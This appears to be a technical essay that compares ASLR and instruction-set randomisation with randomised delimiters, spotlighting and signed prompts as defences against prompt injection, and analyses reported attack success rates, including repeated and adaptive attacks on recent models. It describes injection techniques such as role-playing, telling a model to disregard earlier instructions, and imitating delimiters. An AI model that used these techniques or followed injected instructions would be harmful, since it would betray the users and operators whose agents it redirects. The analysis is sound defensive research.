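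The hardware can also leak addresses. Song, Zhang and Yan (2025), who presented a defence called Oreo at the NDSS security conference, found several ways a processor's internal workings disclose the layout. Such leaks are called side channels because the information escapes through effects such as timing instead of the program's output.

*Comprehensive Kernel Safety in the Spectre Era* (2024) proves that randomisation can protect a kernel in a simplified model without side channels. It also proves that randomisation alone is not enough once the model includes speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it will need them. An earlier version, *On Kernel's Safety in the Spectre Era (Extended Version)* (2024), states the extra condition that the kernel must not reveal its layout through side channels.

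### What a wrong guess costs

A wrong guess usually sends the processor to an address with no usable code, and the program crashes. The design document for PaX describes this as a benefit, because the crashes let a defender detect the attack. Each wrong guess therefore puts the attack at risk, provided that something responds to the crash. The server in Shacham and colleagues' attack replaced each crashed process, so the attack could continue at full speed.

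PaX's developers recommended adding a component that detects and responds to crashes. A comment on LWN, a Linux news site, describes this as part of the ASLR design that most other implementations leave out, although it limits the attacker's overall chance of success. It does this by limiting $q$ in the bound $qV/2^n$, where entropy determines the denominator.

Shacham and colleagues doubted that such a component could work well. An administrator could hardly diagnose the problem within 216 seconds. If the server shut down automatically, anyone able to crash it could take the site offline. Blocking the source of the crashes would fail against an attacker who used a different computer for each attempt.

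A limit on the rate of crashes would still allow an attacker some guesses. If the server tolerated nine crashes a minute, an attacker could make nine guesses a minute, and with 16 bits of entropy and a fixed layout the attack would take about two and a half days on average. The objection is much weaker with more entropy. With 28.8 bits and a new layout after every crash, the attack would take about a century at the same rate.

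Apple makes the services that process incoming iMessages wait before restarting after a crash, according to Groß (2021) of Project Zero. The wait doubles with each further crash, apparently up to 20 minutes. Groß estimates that an attack that depends on repeated crashes would now take several hours to half a day instead of a few minutes. The delays slow an attacker without shutting the service down permanently, although messages presumably have to wait during each one.

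### Instruction-set randomisation

Instruction-set randomisation hides the encoding of a program's instructions instead of their location. The system encodes the program's code with a secret key, and the processor decodes each instruction just before running it. A simple method is XOR, which flips the bits of the instruction wherever the key has a 1. With the key 0110, the instruction 1011 becomes 1101 in memory, and applying the key again restores 1011. If an attacker who doesn't know the key injects 1011, the processor decodes it to 1101, which is either a different instruction or not a valid one.

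Ganesh and colleagues calculate the chance that an injected instruction decodes to something valid. For a 32-bit Arm processor with fewer than $2^7$ instructions, they put it at no more than

$$\frac{2^7}{2^{32}} = \frac{1}{2^{25}}$$

This is too optimistic because it counts each kind of instruction only once. An "add" instruction has a separate encoding for every combination of registers, so far more than $2^7$ of the 32-bit values are valid. However, an attacker needs a particular instruction, and the chance that a random 32-bit key produces it is only 1 in $2^{32}$.

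Instructions of varying length weaken the method. The shortest x86 instructions take up one byte, and Ochoa and colleagues describe an attack that uses them to work out a 32-bit key one byte at a time. Each byte has only 256 possible values, so the key gives much less protection than its full length suggests. The attack requires the key to stay the same between attempts, so changing the key helps much more here than changing the layout does against ordinary address guessing.

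Even a perfectly secret key doesn't stop code reuse, because the program's existing instructions are already correctly encoded. As *Execution Integrity with In-Place Encryption* (2017) points out, an attacker can redirect control to any of them and it will still run. Marking data as non-executable doesn't stop code reuse either, but it blocks injected code without needing a secret.

Decoding can also slow programs down. *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) describes a version built in microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. Five small test programs took 2.5 times as long on average. The researchers assumed that a separate form of code randomisation would deal with reuse.

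Ochoa and colleagues see a use for combining the two kinds of defence. Some attackers reuse existing code only to disable the protection that makes data non-executable, and then run their own instructions. Even if they disable it, instruction-set randomisation can still hinder them, because the processor decodes the injected instructions with a key they don't know.

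## Randomised prompts and delimiters

Many applications put brackets around untrusted text and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. If the brackets never change, an attacker who learns them can include a closing bracket in the text, so that whatever follows appears to come from the developer. Fixed brackets therefore have the same weakness as a fixed memory layout. Several defences make part of the prompt hard to predict, as ASLR does with memory addresses. Their reported attack success rates are low, but little of the protection seems to come from the randomness.

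### Polymorphic prompts

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, change the brackets with every request. Their method, polymorphic prompt assembling (PPA), has five steps:

1. Choose a pair of separators at random from a prepared list. One marks the start of the user's input and the other marks the end.
2. Place the user's input between them.
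3. Choose a template for the system prompt at random. Each template has gaps for the names of the separators.
4. Fill the gaps, so that the system prompt tells the model which separators to look for and to ignore instructions between them.
5. Join the system prompt to the wrapped input and send both to the model.

In the example, the input is a passage about making a hamburger, followed by an instruction to explain how to make a salad. The model should treat all of this as text to summarise. The five steps take 0.06 milliseconds and need no access to the model's weights.

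The method suits applications whose users supply only data to process. A mail agent has to follow its user's instructions, so its developer would need to wrap the emails in separators instead. The prototype wraps only the user's input.

To build the list, Wang and colleagues started with 100 separators and attacked each with variants of 20 strong injections. They kept 20 separators that failed less than 20% of the time, had a language model produce variations on them, and repeated the process. They ended up with 84 separators that each failed at most 10% of the time, with an average failure rate of at most 5%. The best were rows of ten or more ordinary keyboard symbols with a label such as "BEGIN". Separators made of emoji all failed at least 10% of the time.

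These failure rates are for attackers who have not guessed the separator, so secrecy cannot explain why some separators did better than others. A more likely explanation is that a long, labelled row of symbols shows the model more clearly where the data starts.

The wording of the system prompt mattered even more. With the same list of separators and an agent built on GPT-3.5, attack success rates ranged from 21.2% to 94.6% across five styles of template. The best style identified the text between the two separators as the user's input and included an instruction to ignore any instructions in it. The worst defined a "valid input zone" and included a warning in capitals about external commands. Choosing among the five styles with equal probability would have given an average rate of about 47%, more than twice that of the best style alone. Randomising the template can therefore weaken the defence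 unless all the templates are about equally good.

For the main test, Wang and colleagues used the best style and the best separators on an agent that summarises text. They tried 1,200 attacks, 100 for each of 12 known methods, and ran each attack five times on each of four models, all now superseded. The table gives the success rates for all attacks and for three of the methods.

| Model | All attacks | Role-playing | Telling the model to disregard earlier instructions | Special characters that disturb the prompt's structure |
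|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.92% | 2.4% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.28% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.17% | 33.4% | 25.2% | 0.4% |

Wang and colleagues do not report how often the same attacks succeeded with one fixed separator or with none. Their results therefore show that the defence as a whole worked well against these attacks, but not how much the randomness contributed. They leave adaptive attacks and tasks other than summarising to future work.

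### Spotlighting

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to change untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. In each case, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey instructions in the text. In the inbox example, the stranger's request would be changed in one of these ways before it reached the model.

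| Method | What the application does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a marker at each end | <<Please send a greeting>> |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a marker | Please^send^a^greeting |
| Encoding | Converts the text to another alphabet, here base64 | UGxlYXNlIHNlbmQgYSBncmVldGluZw== |

The Microsoft researchers tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on GPT models from 2022 and 2023, using 1,000 documents. Each document contained an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded. Delimiting cut that rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. In a question-answering task with datamarking, the attack success rate was 8.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.0% for GPT-4.

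Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply. If the reply summarised the document and also mentioned the keyword, they counted the attack as failed. They note that a looser definition would give higher success rates.

Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding lowered them sharply because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 could mostly read the encoded text without loss. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

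Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting, since an attacker who has seen the system prompt can write the delimiters too. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker before every call to the model. A marker of $k$ characters, each from a set of $N$, has $N^k$ possible values. Five characters from a set of 32 give about 33.5 million, or 25 bits of entropy, compared with the 16 bits that PaX gave libraries on 32-bit processors. PPA's list of 84 separators gives only 6.4 bits. Hines and colleagues also suggest varying where the markers go, because an attacker's text might contain no spaces to replace. They report no test of the randomised version, and found that the choice of marker made little difference.

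Instruction-set randomisation stores a program's code in a secret encoding so that injected instructions decode to nonsense. Spotlighting can also use an encoding, but it encodes the untrusted data rather than the trusted instructions, and base64 is not secret. The model has to decode the stranger's message correctly to summarise it, so it can also read the request for a greeting. The encoding therefore only makes it very conspicuous that the text is data.

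Later work has been less encouraging. Google's researchers tried a form of datamarking on Gemini that inserted a marker every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. Summaries kept most of their quality, but the researchers expected the method to do poorly against attacks in some languages. If this explanation is right, the markers helped more by making the attacker's words harder to recognise as instructions than by identifying where the words came from.

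Adaptive attacks did far more damage. Narisetty and colleagues report that, in the study of twelve defences by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, these attacks succeeded against spotlighting more than 95% of the time. The rate was also above 95% for "sandwiching", which repeats the user's task after each tool result. The spotlighting figure does not separate the three kinds of spotlighting. The version built into the AgentDojo benchmark is delimiting with fixed markers, which Hines and colleagues advise against. *RAISED* still used that version for comparison in October 2026, so a poor result for "spotlighting" in such comparisons is weak evidence about random markers.

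### Secret words for commands

The nearest relative of instruction-set randomisation is a method that Suo (2024), in *Signed-Prompt*, proposed. It gives trusted instructions a secret form and leaves untrusted text alone. In Suo's example, the secret word for "delete" is "toeowx", and a request to delete a file goes through three stages:

1. An encoder replaces "delete", or any phrase with that meaning, in the user's request with "toeowx".
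2. The model reads the request together with any untrusted text. It produces the real deletion command only in response to "toeowx", and an invalid command in response to "delete".
3. Ordinary software runs the real command and rejects the invalid one.

A stranger's email never passes through the encoder, so a request in it to delete the inbox should lead only to the invalid command.

Suo used GPT-4 as the encoder. It made the replacement correctly for direct requests in several languages and for reworded ones, and in 96.67% of cases where the user only implied that they wanted to delete something. Suo then tested two models on the signed requests: GPT-4, given an explanatory prompt, and ChatGLM-6B, a small open model given extra training. No attack got either model to produce the real command. GPT-4 carried out every signed request, while ChatGLM-6B carried out 73% of those in the multilingual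 group.

The percentages are consistent with groups of about 30 requests, and no successes in 30 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. The attacks were only unsigned requests to delete something, so the results do not show what would happen if an attacker tried to obtain the secret word or to make the model produce the real command without it.

With instruction-set randomisation, an instruction in the wrong encoding loses its meaning, but the model in Signed-Prompt can still interpret an unsigned "delete". Only a prompt or some training is meant to stop it from connecting that word with the real command, so the method still relies on the model behaving as instructed or trained. Signed-Prompt also shares a gap with instruction-set randomisation, which does not stop an attacker from reusing existing code. For example, if the user signs a request to delete an old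 draft, untrusted text may still influence which file the model names.

*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) moves the check outside the model. A trusted party signs templates for the permitted actions with a cryptographic key, and a gate compares each requested action with them. This design is a reference monitor with signed rules and has little in common with a random delimiter. The paper proves that an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting an action that the templates do not cover past the gate, provided that nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same digest. Extra instructions outside the signed part do not change what the gate permits. The entropy of the key gives the protection expected from cryptography here, because software compares signatures exactly and the model does not affect the result.

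### Why more separators barely help

Suppose an application chooses among $N$ equally likely separators. Let $a$ be the attack success rate when the attacker has guessed the separator, and $b$ the rate when the guess is wrong or the attacker has not tried to guess. The overall rate is

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\,a + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) b$$

As $N$ grows, the first term goes to zero and $P$ approaches $b$. The table uses invented values, with $a = 0.9$ throughout. It sets $b$ to 0.05 for the agent and to zero for the program, where a jump to the wrong address almost never does what the attacker wants.

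| Number of equally likely secrets | Agent | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 13.5% | 9% |
| 100 | 5.85% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 5.01% | 0.009% |

Increasing the number of possible secrets from 100 to 10,000 makes an attack on the program a hundred times less likely to succeed, but it lowers the success rate against the agent by less than one percentage point. More entropy cannot bring the agent's rate below 5%.

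Wang and colleagues use the same formula for an attacker who knows the whole list of separators, and assume that a correct guess always works ($a = 1$). They calculate that 100 separators with $b$ at 5% would give a rate of 5.95%, and that 1,000 separators with $b$ at 1% would give 1.10%. Most of that improvement comes from the lower $b$, since 1,000 separators with $b$ still at 5% would give 5.10%.

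The value of $b$ stays above zero because a plain-language instruction, unlike a corrupted pointer, does not need to contain the right address to work. An attacker who asks for a greeting does not have to close a delimiter or know that there is one, since the model reads the request wherever it appears and may act on it. Randomisation removes only the attacks that have to imitate the boundary. PPA's results on Llama 3.3 fit this explanation. Role-playing attacks, which do not depend on the separator, succeeded 33.4% of the time, while attacks that used special characters to disrupt the prompt's structure succeeded 0.4% of the time.

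An application can also block exact imitations of its delimiters without keeping the delimiters secret. StruQ reserves its delimiters and filters them out of the data. Hines and colleagues suggest choosing a marker from a range of characters that ordinary text does not use, so that the application can delete any such characters from the input before adding its own marker. Developers who cannot reserve tokens in someone else's model can use random separators instead, but these also protect only against exact imitations.

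The number of separators may also overstate how much an attacker has to guess. A jump must reach an exact address, whereas a model might accept a string that only resembles the separator. PPA's best separators resemble each other, since the search favoured long rows of symbols with labels. The formula treats every guess as right or wrong, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how well a similar but incorrect separator works.

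### Leaked secrets and failed attempts

A random separator is much more exposed than a memory layout, because the model reads it and may repeat it in its output. This can happen when someone asks about the model's instructions, or when the model quotes a passage and copies the marker with it. Hines and colleagues tell defenders to assume that the attacker has seen the entire system prompt.

Changing the separator for every call limits the harm from a leak, as re-randomisation does for a leaked address, because the old separator no longer works by the time an attacker can use it. An agent that kept one separator for a whole task would lose some of this benefit, because the separator could leak in one step and still be in use when the next untrusted text arrived. Signed-Prompt is even more exposed because its secret words stay the same from one request to the next, and Suo notes that the defence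 depends on those words not leaking.

Failed attempts also hinder the attacker less. Guessing a wrong address usually crashes the program, but when an injection fails, the model normally just does its job. A user who asked for a summary still gets one, and the attacker can send another email.

Some failed attacks can alert the user. Hines and colleagues give an example in which the model summarised an email and added that it seemed to contain instructions about printing a word. But neither spotlighting nor PPA counts such remarks or limits the number of attempts, whereas crashes can restrict how many guesses an attacker gets against a program.

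### What repetition does

The 2025 attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 (4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred) give an idea of how much repeated attempts matter. Narisetty and colleagues attribute these figures to adaptive attacks on coding agents, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* traces them to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's system card for the model describes that benchmark separately from the coding tests. Gray Swan took the benchmark's attacks from a competition in which thousands of people tried to break various models, selecting attacks that had worked on more than one model. Each of the hundred attempts therefore used an attack from this pool.

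If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.047$, this gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, well above the measured rates. Suppose instead that 37% of the cases resisted every attack and that each attempt on the other 63% succeeded 7.5% of the time. The overall rates would then be 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, very close to the measured ones. Other patterns would fit three numbers about as well, and the cases that resisted a hundred attempts might not resist more. In this example, the average for a single attempt overstates the risk in the resistant cases and understates it in the rest.

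Attack success rates for other models of the time rose similarly with repeated attempts, but started higher. A chart from Anthropic's announcement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, shows the rate for Gemini 3 Pro rising from 12.5% with one attempt to 60.7% with ten and 92.0% with a hundred.

In the coding tests, an automated attacker called Shade could refine its attack over 200 attempts. Anthropic ran the same attacker against agents that operate a computer through its screen. The table gives the rates without additional safeguards. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out its thinking before it acted.

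| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.5 with reasoning | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Coding | Opus 4.5 without reasoning | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| Coding | Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.5 with reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.5 without reasoning | 0.7% | 28.6% |

If each attempt had independently had a 0.7% chance of success, about 75% of cases would have been breached within 200 attempts, so here too the weaknesses were concentrated in some of the cases. The computer-use figures at 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 cases. A result of zero in so small a test does not rule out a substantial risk, and Anthropic said that it would develop stronger attacks.

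Newer models do much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark of 0.1% for one attempt and near zero for a hundred. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Claude models had nearly saturated that benchmark, so Anthropic developed a replacement with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that work on a wide range of targets.

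Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results on the new benchmark. The attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has since called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on this benchmark. The 2.0% is not directly comparable with the 63.0% from the 2025 test because the attacks and the number of attempts differ.

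In the formula for separators, these gains come from a lower $b$. A model that resists plain-language instructions is safer whether or not the attacker knows the delimiters. By contrast, in the invented example with $b$ at 5%, increasing the number of separators from 100 to 10,000 would only reduce the chance of a success within ten independent attempts from 45% to 40%.

An attacker can also repeat one attack across many targets. According to Anthropic's system card, a single injection on a public web page could redirect any agent that reads the page. At a success rate of 0.2%, an injection on a page read by 100,000 agents would redirect about 200 of them. ASLR was meant to prevent this kind of reuse against programs. Giving each agent its own separators does not prevent it, because the same plain sentence can work on every agent.
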